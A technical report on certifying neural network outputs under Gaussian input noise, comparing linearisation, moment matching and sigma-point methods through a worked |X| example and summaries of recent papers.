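# Certifying neural network outputs under Gaussian input noise by moment propagation

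## The question, and what counts as a certificate

Moment propagation calculates how a neural network's output varies when its input is random. A neural network turns one list of numbers, such as sensor readings or the pixels of an image, into another, such as a steering angle or a score for each possible label. After training, its weights stay fixed, so the same input always produces the same output. But real inputs are noisy, which makes the output uncertain. Monte Carlo sampling estimates this uncertainty by running the network on thousands of randomly drawn noisy inputs and averaging the results. Moment propagation instead makes a single pass through the network, carrying a few statistics of the noise (its mean, its variance and sometimes more) from layer to layer.

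People want this for different reasons. Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024), in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*, want to know how likely a network is to fail in vehicles, industrial robots and medicine. Kuang and Lin (2026), in *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks*, also want to track moving systems from noisy measurements. At the Alignment Research Center, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, are concerned with events that would be disastrous even once but are so rare that sampling may never produce one during training. A rough estimate of the output is enough for some of these purposes, but others require a certificate, which is a proven statement about how the output of one particular network behaves.

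### The problem and a small example

The trained network f takes a random input X that follows a Gaussian distribution N(μ, Σ), the bell curve extended to several dimensions. The vector μ holds the mean of each coordinate. The covariance matrix Σ has the variances of the coordinates on its diagonal and, off the diagonal, numbers that measure how each pair of coordinates varies together. The task is to find the probability distribution of the output f(X), or at least the probability that f(X) lands in some forbidden set. For a classifier, as Kuang and Lin point out, the forbidden event might be that a wrong label i scores higher than the correct label i*, which has probability P(f_i(X) > f_i*(X)).

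Here the network's weights are fixed and only the input is random. Much of the theory of wide networks covers the reverse case, with a fixed input and random weights, and its formulas look confusingly similar.

Each layer of a standard network first computes y = Ax + b from its input x, where the matrix A holds the weights and the vector b holds the biases. The entries of y are called pre-activations. The layer then applies a fixed nonlinear function to each pre-activation separately. A common choice is ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

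The smallest network that shows the difficulties has one input, two hidden neurons and one output. Let X have mean 1 and variance 1. The hidden neurons have weights 1 and −1 and no biases, so their pre-activations are X and −X, and the output adds the two results:

Y = ReLU(X) + ReLU(−X) = |X|.

The forbidden event is Y > 3. We apply every method in the later sections to this network. Its output is the absolute value of its input, so the right answers take only a few lines to derive. Let φ be the density of the standard Gaussian (mean 0, variance 1) and Φ its cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability of a value at or below a given point.

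- The mean of Y is 2φ(1) + Φ(1) − Φ(−1) = 0.484 + 0.683 = 1.167.
- Squaring removes the sign, so Y² has the same mean as X², which is 1² + 1 = 2. The variance of Y is therefore 2 − 1.1666² = 0.639.
- Y exceeds 3 when X is above 3 or below −3. Those probabilities are 0.02275 and 0.00003, which gives P(Y > 3) = 0.0228, or about one draw in 44.

The network is tiny but difficult to analyze. Its output has a kink at input zero, only one standard deviation from the mean input. Its two hidden neurons are completely dependent, since one is active exactly when the other is not. The forbidden event lies in the tail of the output distribution, where an approximation with an accurate mean and variance can still be badly wrong.

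### What a layer does to a mean and a covariance

The weights and biases cause no trouble at all. If x has mean μ and covariance Σ, then y = Ax + b has mean Aμ + b. Subtracting the means leaves y − E[y] = A(x − μ), and multiplying this vector by its own transpose and averaging gives the covariance AΣAᵀ. So an affine layer, one without a nonlinearity, acts on the two statistics by an exact rule:

(μ, Σ) → (Aμ + b, AΣAᵀ).

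The rule holds for any distribution of x. If x is Gaussian, y is also Gaussian, so its mean and covariance determine its distribution. The rule is therefore sufficient for a network made only of affine layers. In the example, it gives the exact moments of the pre-activations X and −X: means 1 and −1, variances 1 and 1, and covariance −1.

ReLU spoils this in two ways. First, the mean after a ReLU depends on the whole shape of the distribution before it. A standard Gaussian and a fair coin that pays +1 or −1 both have mean 0 and variance 1, yet the mean after ReLU is 0.399 for the Gaussian and 0.5 for the coin. Second, ReLU turns a Gaussian input into a non-Gaussian output. In the example, ReLU(X) is exactly zero with probability 0.159 and ReLU(−X) with probability 0.841, whereas a Gaussian with positive variance gives every single point probability zero. The mean and covariance after the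 first hidden layer can still be calculated exactly, because the pre-activations there are Gaussian (a later section gives the formulas). From the second nonlinearity onwards, the method has no record of the shape of the input distribution.

Most of the methods therefore rely on an assumption that is not exactly true. Wright and colleagues assume that the input to every nonlinearity is Gaussian. They justify this loosely by the central limit theorem, because each pre-activation in a wide layer is a sum of many terms, and such sums tend towards a Gaussian. The tendency weakens when the terms are correlated or a few of them dominate. Even exact values for the mean and variance would not determine the tail probability. A variable with mean 0 and variance 1 can reach 2 or more with any probability from 0 to 0.2, depending on its distribution. For a Gaussian, the probability is 0.023.

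Tracking covariances also takes a lot of memory in high dimensions. A layer of n neurons has a covariance matrix with n² entries. At width 1,000 that is a million numbers, or only 4 megabytes at four bytes each. But a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates, so its full matrix has 22.7 billion entries and takes up 91 gigabytes. If the noise on each pixel is independent, the matrix starts out diagonal, but the first layer of weights mixes the pixels and generally makes the off-diagonal entries nonzero.

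Computing time grows faster still. Computing AΣAᵀ for a layer with n inputs and n outputs takes two matrix products, roughly 2n³ multiplications, while running one sample through the layer takes n². Wright and colleagues give the order as n³ for the moments and sn² for s samples. A covariance pass takes about as much computation as 2n ordinary runs of the network. At width 1,000, that is equivalent to 2,000 samples, enough to estimate the mean output to within about 2 per cent of the output's standard deviation. If only the mean is needed, a covariance method at that width has to be more accurate than this to be worth running.

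### Why the exact distribution is out of reach

In principle, one can compute the exact answer for a ReLU network by adding up the contributions of all its activation patterns. An activation pattern specifies which neurons are active and which are at zero, and under any one pattern the network is a single affine map. *ReLU Networks as Random Functions* (2025) equates the probability that the network acts as a particular affine map with the probability of the matching pattern. The example has two patterns, one where the network computes x (probability 0.841) and one where it computes −x (probability 0.159). But m neurons allow up to 2ᵐ patterns, and the probability of each is an integral of the Gaussian density over a polyhedral region, which in general has no closed form.

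A cleverer method might avoid the list, but *Computational Math with Neural Networks is Hard* (Feischl and Zehetgruber, 2025) proves a limit on what such a method can do. The proof turns a logical formula in n true-or-false variables into a ReLU network with three hidden layers. If no assignment of the variables satisfies the formula, the network's output is zero on the whole unit cube. If some assignment does, the output equals 1 near the corner that matches it, and the average output over the cube is at least (2 + δ)⁻ⁿ, where δ can be any positive number, however small. A method that can distinguish this tiny average from zero can therefore decide whether the formula has a solution.

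Sampling needs on the order of 2ⁿ runs to detect such a small average, about as many as it takes to try every assignment. Its error shrinks like N^(−1/2) with the running time N. An algorithm whose error shrank with a larger exponent would need substantially fewer steps than exhaustive search. The strong exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture that many computer scientists believe, rules this out. If the conjecture holds, no algorithm can improve on the exponent 1/2 for these networks, even if it reads all the weights, and plain Monte Carlo comes arbitrarily close to that exponent. The networks in the construction are otherwise quite ordinary, since they are sparse and shallow and have bounded weights. This limit does not apply to networks with a single hidden layer, for which Feischl and Zehetgruber give fast algorithms.

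Their theorem concerns inputs spread evenly over a cube or another bounded region, but a short argument based on counting extends the hardness to Gaussian inputs. Two ReLUs in front of each input of their network can form a steep ramp that climbs from 0 to 1 over an interval of width 1/k centred on zero. A standard Gaussian input then arrives as 0 or 1 with equal probability, unless it falls on the ramp, which happens with probability below 0.4/k. With n inputs, the expected output differs from the fraction of satisfying assignments by less than 0.4n/k. If k = n·2ⁿ, multiplying the expected output by 2ⁿ and rounding to the nearest integer gives the number of satisfying assignments. Counting these is the standard hard problem in #P (pronounced "sharp P"), a class of counting problems that is at least as hard as the yes-or-no class NP. Computing the mean output under Gaussian noise exactly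 is therefore #P-hard. Kuang and Lin state hardness results of this sort in passing, without proof.

Depth alone can cause the problem, even in low dimension. *The Complexity of ReLU Network Synthesis from a Parameter Multiset* (Myrisiotis, 2026) considers ReLU networks with a single input, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. For these networks, deciding whether the mean squared output reaches a given threshold is as hard as comparing a sum of exponentially many fractions with that threshold. The exact value can also be too long to write down, because for some networks whose description takes about n log n bits, its denominator needs on the order of 2ⁿ bits.

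All of this concerns worst-case networks and the last digits of the answer. Sampling still gives three correct digits of an average with little computation if the average is not too small, and nobody has shown that trained networks resemble encoded logic puzzles. For wide networks with random weights, the best algorithm from Wu and colleagues reaches a typical error ε in time of order n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for Monte Carlo sampling. It is faster by a factor of the width n, with the same dependence on ε.

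### Four kinds of result

Since the exact distribution is generally unavailable, the methods deliver something weaker, and they differ in what one may conclude from it.

An estimate is a computed value with no proven limit on its error for the network at hand. It may be very accurate or badly wrong, and the calculation doesn't show which. Kuang and Lin build a small network in which a hidden neuron takes the values 0 and 2 with equal probability, and the output is a constant α if that neuron exceeds 3 and zero otherwise. The neuron never exceeds 3, so the output is always zero. But the neuron has mean 1 and variance 1, and a Gaussian with those moments exceeds 3 with probability 0.023. A method that keeps only the two moments and treats the neuron as Gaussian therefore estimates the mean output as 0.023α, which is an error of about 23,000 if α is a million.

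A rate describes how the error behaves in some limit, for instance as the noise shrinks or the network widens. Kuang and Lin prove that if the standard deviation of the input shrinks in proportion to 1/λ, the error of their method shrinks at least as fast as 1/λ⁴. They measure that error by comparing averages of smooth functions of the output, and they assume smooth nonlinearities. ReLU has a kink, and the function that marks outputs as allowed or forbidden has a jump, so the theorem does not directly cover either half of the running example. Wu and colleagues prove a rate for growing width, which holds on average over random weights, at fixed depth and for polynomial nonlinearities. In their experiments with ReLU networks of width 256 and eight hidden layers, the more elaborate versions of the algorithm did worse than sampling, although according to the theory they would beat it again at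 some larger width. Rates are good reasons to prefer one method to another, but a rate alone does not certify anything about the network in question, because it contains constants that nobody has worked out for that network.

An outright bound counts as a certificate. It consists of two numbers and a proof that the true probability for this network and this noise lies between them. Kofnov, Kapla and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks*, construct two curves that enclose the whole cumulative distribution function of the output. In the running example, any interval proven to contain 0.0228 is a valid certificate of this type. The interval from 0 to 1 is valid for every network but gives no information, so tightness, the closeness of a bound to the true value, matters as much as validity.

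The remaining kind is a bound that holds with a stated confidence, usually obtained by sampling. For example, if 1,000 independent draws produce no forbidden output, the probability of one is below 0.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The proof is as rigorous as for an outright bound, but an unlucky set of draws can make the bound wrong. The two percentages are easy to confuse: the 0.3 per cent limits the probability of a forbidden output under the noise, and the 95 per cent is the confidence that the sampling has given a correct bound.

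In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) propose measuring robustness by the smallest θ such that the network's mean squared error on a data set stays at or below θ with probability at least 1 − α under Gaussian input noise. They set α to 0.05, so the error may exceed θ for at most 5 per cent of noise draws. They then estimate θ by sampling, and the estimate can be too low. Turning it into a certificate requires a second percentage, for the risk that the estimate is too low.

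In this report, a "certificate" is a bound that holds either with certainty or with a stated confidence. Estimates and rates do not count, however well they perform in tests.

### How this differs from worst-case robustness

The better-known form of neural network verification checks whether any input in a region can produce a forbidden output. In the running example, inputs between 0 and 2 give outputs of at most 2, so that region is safe. The region between −2 and 4 fails because it includes inputs above 3. Both answers are correct, but the failure probability of 0.0228 can't be inferred from either. This worst-case problem is also no easier in general, because Feischl and Zehetgruber's network has an output above one half somewhere on the cube exactly when its formula has a solution.

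The gap between the two questions widens with dimension. Suppose an image has 784 pixels, each with independent noise of standard deviation σ. The length of the noise vector is close to σ√784 = 28σ, so a ball must have about that radius to contain typical noise. A worst-case analysis of the ball must also cover a shift of the full 28σ in the most damaging direction, whereas random noise moves the image by only about σ in any direction fixed in advance. A network can therefore fail the worst-case test even if random noise almost never makes it err.

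When an attacker picks the input, the worst case is the right thing to study, because a low failure probability gives no protection. For a noisy sensor, worst-case analysis is usually too pessimistic. It is also incomplete, because Gaussian noise can fall outside any bounded region the analysis covers. A worst-case proof can still bound the probability of failure. If no input in a region fails, that probability is at most the probability that the noisy input falls outside the region.

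## Linearising the network around the mean input

The cheapest way to carry noise through a network is to treat the network as an affine map over the range of the noise. Write the input as X = μ + ε, where ε has mean zero and covariance Σ. A first-order Taylor expansion around μ gives

f(μ + ε) ≈ f(μ) + Jε.

The matrix J is the Jacobian. Its entry in row i and column j is the derivative of output i with respect to input j at the point μ. The right-hand side is affine in ε, so the exact rule for affine layers now covers the whole network:

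output mean ≈ f(μ), output covariance ≈ JΣJᵀ.

If the input noise is Gaussian, the approximate output is also Gaussian, so we can compute a failure probability directly. For a classifier, let f_i − f_i* be the wrong label's score minus the correct label's, and let g be the gradient of this difference at μ. The estimated probability that the wrong label scores higher than the correct one is Φ((f_i(μ) − f_i*(μ)) / √(gᵀΣg)).

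In the running example, the second hidden neuron is off at the mean input of 1, so the network computes x there and J = 1. Linearisation therefore replaces the true output distribution with N(1, 1), which has mean 1 instead of 1.167 and variance 1 instead of 0.639. It also gives negative outputs a probability of 0.159, although |X| is never negative. Its value for P(Y > 3), 0.0228, is still correct to three digits, because almost all the inputs that cause a forbidden output lie above 3, on the same linear piece as the mean, where the tangent and the network coincide. Linearisation misses only the very rare inputs below −3.

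### Layer by layer or in one pass

The mean takes one ordinary run of the network. There are two ways to get the covariance. Titensky, Jananthan and Kepner (2018), in *Uncertainty Propagation in Deep Neural Networks Using Extended Kalman Filtering*, went layer by layer. The extended Kalman filter tracks a moving system from noisy measurements by linearising its dynamics at every time step, and they treated each layer of the network as a time step. Their update is

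Σ_ℓ = F_ℓ Σ_{ℓ−1} F_ℓᵀ + Q_ℓ.

For a ReLU layer, F_ℓ is the weight matrix with the rows of inactive neurons set to zero. The extra term Q_ℓ is meant to represent the network's own error.

Titensky and colleagues tested this on a network with five hidden layers of 256 neurons, trained on MNIST handwritten digits. They took one image of a nine and added noise to each pixel with a standard deviation of 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1. Without the Q terms, the standard deviations of the ten outputs were very close to those from 5,000 random samples. A single image is weak evidence, though. The Q terms are also doubtful, because they estimate Q_ℓ from the spread of a layer's activations over 10,000 different images. It therefore mostly measures how much digits differ from one another, and would be large even for a perfect network. Once they included Q, raising the input noise hardly changed the result.

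The second way skips the intermediate covariances. By the chain rule, J is the product of the layer Jacobians, so one can compute J first and form JΣJᵀ once at the end. The result is the same if there are no Q terms. Backpropagation yields one row of J per backward pass, and a forward variant yields one column per pass. Petersen, Mishra and colleagues (2024) report in *Uncertainty Quantification via Stable Distribution Propagation* that computing J takes roughly as many network evaluations as there are inputs or outputs, whichever is fewer. For the 224 by 224 colour image of the previous section, a classifier with ten outputs needs about ten backward passes, and if the pixel noise is independent, there is no need to store the input's full covariance matrix. Computing the probability of one particular confusion between two labels requires only the gradient g, which takes a single backward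 pass.

### Stable distributions and Cauchy noise

Petersen and colleagues noticed that linearisation does not need the noise to have moments at all. A family of distributions is stable if sums and rescaled copies of independent members stay in the family. Gaussians are the familiar case. Another is the Cauchy distribution, which has a similar bell shape but tails so heavy that it has neither a mean nor a variance. A location (its median) and a scale γ describe it instead. Methods that match means and variances have nothing to work with here, but an affine map still acts on a Cauchy variable by a simple rule. If the inputs carry independent Cauchy noise with scales γ_j, the linearised output i has location f_i(μ) and scale

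Σ_j |J_ij| γ_j.

Under Cauchy noise, the scale of the linearised output is the sum of the absolute values of each derivative times its input's scale, whereas under Gaussian noise the variance is the sum of the squares. If a network has 784 inputs of scale 1 and every derivative is 1, the output has scale 784 under Cauchy noise but a standard deviation of 28 under Gaussian noise.

With heavy-tailed noise, the input also leaves its linear piece more often. If the noise in the running example is Cauchy with location 1 and scale 1, linearisation gives P(Y > 3) as 0.148, but the true value is 0.226 because inputs below −3 are no longer rare.

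Their main theoretical result is that, for a single ReLU neuron whose pre-activation is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, linearisation gives the Gaussian closest to the true output distribution in total variation distance. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. The linearised output is N(μ, σ²) if μ is at least zero, and the constant 0 otherwise. The constant counts as a degenerate Gaussian, one that puts all its probability on a single point, and the result allows all such Gaussians as candidates.

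Let p₀ be the probability that the ReLU outputs exactly zero. Every Gaussian with positive variance gives the point zero a probability of 0, so its error is at least p₀. The error of N(μ, σ²) is exactly p₀, because it agrees with the true distribution on all positive values. The error of a constant 0 is 1 − p₀. If μ is positive, p₀ is below one half, so N(μ, σ²) has the smaller error. If μ is negative, p₀ exceeds one half, so the constant 0 does. The same argument works for Cauchy noise.

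The best available distance is still Φ(−|μ|/σ), which rises to one half when the mean is at the kink. The optimality also does not extend to two neurons. In the running example, N(1, 1) is at a distance of 0.159 from the true output distribution, while a Gaussian with the correct mean and variance is at about 0.154.

For deeper networks, Petersen and colleagues rely on experiments. They trained ten networks of width 100 for each depth on Iris, a small data set with four measurements per flower and three species, and used a million samples as the ground truth. The table gives the overlap between the computed and the true output distribution (1 minus the total variation distance, so 1 is a perfect match). They compare their method with DVIA, an approximate form of moment matching that keeps all the covariances.

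| Input noise σ | 1 ReLU layer: linearisation / DVIA | 4 ReLU layers | 24 ReLU layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.987 / 0.988 | 0.979 / 0.972 | 0.924 / 0.832 |
| 1 | 0.958 / 0.962 | 0.875 / 0.852 | 0.759 / 0.624 |
| 10 | 0.865 / 0.898 | 0.759 / 0.704 | 0.616 / 0.467 |
| 100 | 0.816 / 0.861 | 0.688 / 0.585 | 0.556 / 0.448 |

DVIA is slightly ahead with one layer, and linearisation wins in the deep networks. But the choice of score helps linearisation. On the four-layer networks at σ = 1, the team also fitted a Gaussian to the outputs of 1,000 random samples, whose mean and covariance must be nearly right. It scored 0.793, well below linearisation's 0.875, and 100 samples did just as well as 1,000. So a high overlap says little about the moments. Indeed, the linearised standard deviations were too large by a factor of 2.0 to 2.9 once σ reached 10, a noise level far above the spread of the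 flower measurements. DVIA's were too small by similar factors at the highest noise levels. On the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other, the two methods were practically tied: 6.62 for linearisation and 6.41 for DVIA at σ = 1, with a spread of more than 3 between trained networks. (Anyone checking the paper should know that the 100-sample column in its main comparison repeats the appendix's figures for five samples, which makes sampling look worse than it was.)

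The method also runs on networks of realistic size. It was tested on ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, with 500 CIFAR-10 images. The predicted distribution over the ten labels differed from the sampled one by 0.0007 in total variation at σ = 0.01 and by 0.037 at σ = 0.1. An epoch on one graphics card took 9.85 seconds without propagation and 251 seconds with the full output covariance, about 25 times as long. For a three-layer convolutional network, the factor was 3.3. DVIA required too much computation to run in either setting. The team estimates that one DVIA pass through one of their MNIST networks would take as much computation as 12,500 ordinary passes.

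### Near a kink

If the mean of the running example moves from 1 to 0.1 and the variance stays at 1, the tangent still has slope 1, so linearisation gives N(0.1, 1). The true mean is 0.802, eight times as large, and the true variance is 0.367. Linearisation now also underestimates the tail probability, giving P(Y > 3) as 0.0019 instead of 0.0028, because inputs below −3 account for a third of the forbidden outputs.

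When the mean is exactly 0, linearisation wrongly predicts that the output is always zero, with no uncertainty. Software has to assign ReLU a derivative at its kink, usually 0 or 1. If the derivative is 0, neither neuron contributes to J, and if it is 1, their contributions cancel, so J is 0 either way.

Linearisation can err in the same direction on a less contrived network, such as the single neuron Y = 1,000 · ReLU(X − 0.01), where X is a standard Gaussian. The neuron is off at the mean input, so the linearised output is the constant 0 and the estimated probability of exceeding 3 is zero. The true probability is about 0.49, and underestimating risk is the worse error in a safety estimate. The calculation can't reveal this error, because a neuron that is off at μ contributes nothing to the Jacobian, however close it is to switching on.

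### Does it survive large perturbations?

Diamzon and Venturi (2025), in *Uncertainty propagation in feed-forward neural network models*, are much more optimistic about linearisation. They report that it gives accurate statistics even for large input perturbations in networks with leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small slope (here 0.01) instead of setting them to zero. According to them, the errors from individual neurons tend to cancel as they pass through the layers.

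The networks tested had 1, 5 or 20 layers of 64 neurons. Each had learned to approximate a fixed mathematical operation on functions, taking 31 values of one function as input and returning 31 values of another. The noise was uniform between −β and β on every input, and 100,000 random samples served as the reference. When the operation was linear, the computed densities matched the sampled ones even at β = 2. For a nonlinear operation, small discrepancies appeared from β = 1 upwards, with lopsided densities and heavier tails in places. The moments were less affected, and at β = 1.5 the ten reported correlations between outputs were within 0.05 of the sampled values.

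These successes are real, but the test functions were well suited to the method. A network that has learned a linear operation is close to linear as a whole, even if its individual neurons are not, and the nonlinear operation was only a linear term plus a quadratic one. A classifier with sharp boundaries between labels is further from linear. The leaky slope does not by itself make the linearisation accurate either. With leaky ReLUs the running example computes 0.99|X|, and the linearised mean is 0.99 when the true mean is 1.155, the same relative error as before.

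Diamzon and Venturi also observe that the error seems to shrink with depth, and suggest that linearisation works best for deep networks. This cannot be true in general. Adding nineteen layers that copy their input to the end of the leaky version of the running example leaves the error exactly the same, because leaky ReLU does not change positive numbers. The quantity they plot is also incomplete, since it includes the error that arises in the last hidden layer but omits the part of the earlier layers' errors that passes linearly through that layer to the output.

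A follow-up paper from the same group, *Uncertainty propagation in auto-regressive random neural network models* (Adams and Venturi, 2026), gives a further reason for caution. Adams and Venturi feed a network's output back in as its next input, as in step-by-step forecasting. They also let the weights be random, which adds a second Jacobian for the weights and terms for the correlation that builds up between the weights and the state. Running a network of H layers for T steps amounts to running one network of TH layers. The variances from a single linearised Gaussian grew rapidly within a fairly short time and the predictions became unstable, contrary to what we would expect if errors cancelled with depth.

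A single neuron with a sine activation shows how this can happen. Let Y = sin(X), where X has mean 0 and variance σ². The slope at 0 is 1, so linearisation gives an output variance of σ², while the true variance is (1 − e^(−2σ²))/2. The linearised and true variances are 0.0100 and 0.0099 at σ = 0.1, 1 and 0.43 at σ = 1, and 100 and 0.5 at σ = 10. The true variance stays below one half because the sine folds widely spread inputs back into the interval from −1 to 1, while the tangent keeps rising. The problem is milder in a ReLU network with a fixed number of layers. Under very large noise its output grows in proportion to σ, as the tangent does, so the ratio between the two standard deviations generally settles at a constant. That fits the Iris results, where the overestimate levelled off between σ = 100 and σ = 1,000. But a forecast of a chaotic system behaves like the sine. Small differences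 grow exponentially at first, but the states stay within a bounded region, and a tangent can reproduce only the growth.

Adams and Venturi address this by linearising in many places at once. They follow a cloud of points, each with its own small Gaussian, and every few steps they replace each point with a random draw from its Gaussian and reset the covariance to zero. The interval between resets needs tuning. If it is too long, the local Gaussians outgrow the range where the tangent is accurate, and if it is too short, the cloud stays too narrow and understates the uncertainty. They report accurate results up to the predictability horizon for two standard chaotic systems, the Lorenz-63 equations and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation. The drawback is that the method now relies partly on sampling.

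### Repairs that average over the noise

Keeping more terms of the Taylor series makes linearisation more accurate for smooth networks. The error in the mean starts at order σ², and the second-derivative term removes that part, leaving an error of order σ⁴ (Kuang and Lin's moment matching also reaches this order). Extra terms don't help for ReLU networks, because all the higher terms of a ReLU's Taylor series vanish. Titensky and colleagues count this in favour of linearisation, but the approximation still misses any kink some distance from μ, since the derivatives at μ don't depend on it.

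Stochastic linearisation uses the noise to choose the line. For a neuron with nonlinearity h and Gaussian pre-activation U of mean m and standard deviation s, it picks the a and b that minimise the mean squared error E[(h(U) − a − b(U − m))²]. The solution is a = E[h(U)] and b = E[h′(U)], the average slope over the noise. For ReLU this gives

a = mΦ(m/s) + sφ(m/s), b = Φ(m/s).

The slope now rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the neuron's mean crosses the kink, instead of jumping, and a neuron that is off at μ still contributes. But the method needs the standard deviation of every pre-activation, so one Jacobian at the mean input is no longer enough. It also discards the error of the linear fit, so for a single Gaussian pre-activation it can only underestimate the variance.

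Expanding h(U) in Hermite polynomials recovers some of that loss. If U = m + sZ with Z standard Gaussian, the polynomials are 1, Z, Z² − 1, Z³ − 3Z and so on. The first two terms of the expansion are stochastic linearisation. The polynomials are uncorrelated under Gaussian noise, so each further term adds a non-negative amount to the variance, and the total rises towards the true value. In the running example with mean 1, the total is 0.466 with the linear term, 0.583 with the quadratic and 0.622 with the cubic, while the true variance is 0.639. The table compares the methods at both means.

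| Method | Mean input 1: mean, variance, P(Y > 3) | Mean input 0.1: mean, variance, P(Y > 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1.167, 0.639, 0.0228 | 0.802, 0.367, 0.0028 |
| Linearisation | 1, 1, 0.0228 | 0.1, 1, 0.0019 |
| Stochastic linearisation | 1.167, 0.466, 0.0036 | 0.802, 0.006, practically 0 |
| Quadratic expansion | 1.167, 0.583, 0.0329 | 0.802, 0.321, 0.0109 |

Stochastic linearisation and the quadratic both give the exact mean, but both make the tail probability less accurate. Stochastic linearisation does particularly badly at 0.1, where the rising and falling halves of |x| average out to a nearly flat line. The quadratic restores most of the variance, but it grows faster than |x| far from the kink and overstates the tail probability almost fourfold. The ranking of these methods therefore depends on whether one wants the moments or the failure probability.

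The expansion of the whole network also becomes large very quickly. A full quadratic in 784 inputs has 308,505 coefficients for each output. Expanding each neuron separately avoids this, but from the second hidden layer onwards it again assumes that the pre-activations are Gaussian.

### From estimate to certificate

Linearisation alone gives an estimate. In the one-neuron example above, its estimate of a probability is off by 0.49, and this error cannot be detected from f(μ) and J.

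For ReLU networks, however, a simple argument can turn the estimate into a bound. Linearisation is exact for every perturbation that leaves the activation pattern unchanged, as Adams and Venturi point out for leaky ReLU. Let q be the probability that the noise changes the pattern. The linearised and true outputs can differ only in that case, so their probabilities of any forbidden event differ by at most q. If the pattern changes, the linearised pre-activation of at least one hidden neuron must change sign. For neuron i this has probability Φ(−|h_i|/s_i), where h_i is the neuron's pre-activation at μ and s_i is the standard deviation that linearisation assigns to that pre-activation. The sum of these probabilities over all hidden neurons is an upper bound on q.

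In the running example q is 0.159, so we can certify only that P(Y > 3) is at most 0.182. If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.25 instead of 1, q would be 0.00003 and the certificate would be excellent. Large networks are harder because the limit on q is a sum over all hidden neurons. If all 1,280 hidden neurons of the MNIST network above were 4.4 standard deviations from their kinks, the limit would be 0.007, but a single neuron half a standard deviation away adds 0.31. The bound is also loose because it counts every neuron that switches in full, even if the switch barely changes the output. Linear functions that provably stay above and below the network, covered in a later section, avoid this problem.

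## Sigma points: running a few chosen inputs

Linearisation misses any kink away from the mean input. The unscented transform, which Julier and Uhlmann developed in the 1990s for tracking moving systems, instead runs the network on a small set of inputs spread around the mean. These inputs, called sigma points, are chosen and weighted so that their weighted mean and covariance exactly match those of the input noise. The procedure uses no randomness or derivatives.

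### The points and the weights

For a network with n inputs, first factor the covariance matrix as Σ = LLᵀ and write L_i for column i of L. The 2n + 1 sigma points are

χ₀ = μ, χ_i = μ + √(n + κ) L_i, χ_{n+i} = μ − √(n + κ) L_i (i = 1, …, n).

The number κ, which must be greater than −n, sets how far out the points lie. The central point has weight w₀ = κ/(n + κ) and every other point has weight 1/(2(n + κ)), so the weights sum to 1. The deviations in each pair cancel, which leaves the mean at μ, and each pair adds L_iL_iᵀ to the covariance, which makes Σ in total. After running the network on every point, we take weighted averages of the outputs:

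m = Σ_j w_j f(χ_j), output covariance ≈ Σ_j w_j (f(χ_j) − m)(f(χ_j) − m)ᵀ.

In the running example n is 1, and the usual choice for one input is κ = 2. The sigma points are 1 and 1 ± √3, with weights 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, and the network's outputs there are 1, 2.732 and 0.732. These give a mean of 1.244 and a variance of 0.452, while the true values are 1.167 and 0.639. The weighted average of Y² is exactly 2, which is correct, so the error in the variance comes entirely from the error in the mean. None of the three outputs exceeds 3, so adding up the weights of the points with forbidden outputs would give a probability of zero. Fitting a Gaussian to the two moments gives P(Y > 3) = 0.0045, about a fifth of the true value.

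### Exact for cubics, but not at a kink

The weighted average of the outputs equals the true mean whenever the network is a polynomial of degree three or less, because the first and second moments match by construction and all odd powers of the deviation average to zero under both the Gaussian and the symmetric points. Errors first appear at the fourth power. A standard Gaussian variable has an average fourth power of 3, while the sigma points give n + κ. Choosing κ = 3 − n makes the two equal. For one input this gives κ = 2, and the rule is then exact up to degree five. With several inputs, no κ removes all the fourth-order errors. If the inputs are independent and the points lie along the coordinate axes, a mixed term such as x₁²x₂² is zero at every point, while its true average for standard Gaussians is 1.

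The covariance is exact for a smaller class of networks, because computing it involves squaring the output. It is exact for affine networks but generally not for quadratic ones. Suppose the output is x₁x₂ and the inputs are independent standard Gaussians, so the true variance is 1. If the sigma points lie on the axes, they all give an output of zero, so the estimated variance is 0. Rotating L by 45 degrees gives an equally valid factor of Σ, but with κ = 1 the estimated variance becomes 1.5.

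For a smooth network and noise of standard deviation σ, these errors shrink like σ⁴ in both the mean and the covariance, whereas linearisation's error in the mean shrinks like σ². Kuang and Lin group sigma points with linearisation as less accurate than moment matching for small noise, but for a fixed κ the errors of sigma points and moment matching are of the same order and differ only in their constants.

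None of this applies at a ReLU's kink, where there is no Taylor series to match. Ko and Shafieezadeh (2026), in *Unscented KalmanNet*, write that the transform is accurate to at least second order in the Taylor expansion "regardless of differentiability", which cannot be right. If the mean of the running example moves to 0, the three points with κ = 2 give an output mean of 0.577σ, and the true mean is 0.798σ. The relative error is 28 per cent however small the noise is. (Linearisation does worse here, since it gives zero.)

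### Choosing the spread

The answer in the running example depends heavily on κ.

| κ | Mean | Variance | P(Y > 3) from a Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.0228 |
| 0.5 | 1.150 | 0.678 | 0.0123 |
| 2 | 1.244 | 0.452 | 0.0045 |
| 8 | 1.222 | 0.506 | 0.0062 |
| Exact | 1.167 | 0.639 | 0.0228 |

A κ of about 0.61 would give both moments exactly. If the mean input were 0.1 instead of 1, the right value would be 0.73, and finding either value requires already knowing those moments.

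Setting κ = 0.5 gives all the points equal weight. Janjoš, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2023) use equal weights in *Unscented Autoencoder* when they pass sigma points through the decoder of an image-generating network. Their formula for the points leaves κ free, but equal weights reproduce the covariance only when κ = 0.5. They accept a possible bias in exchange for less random variation during training.

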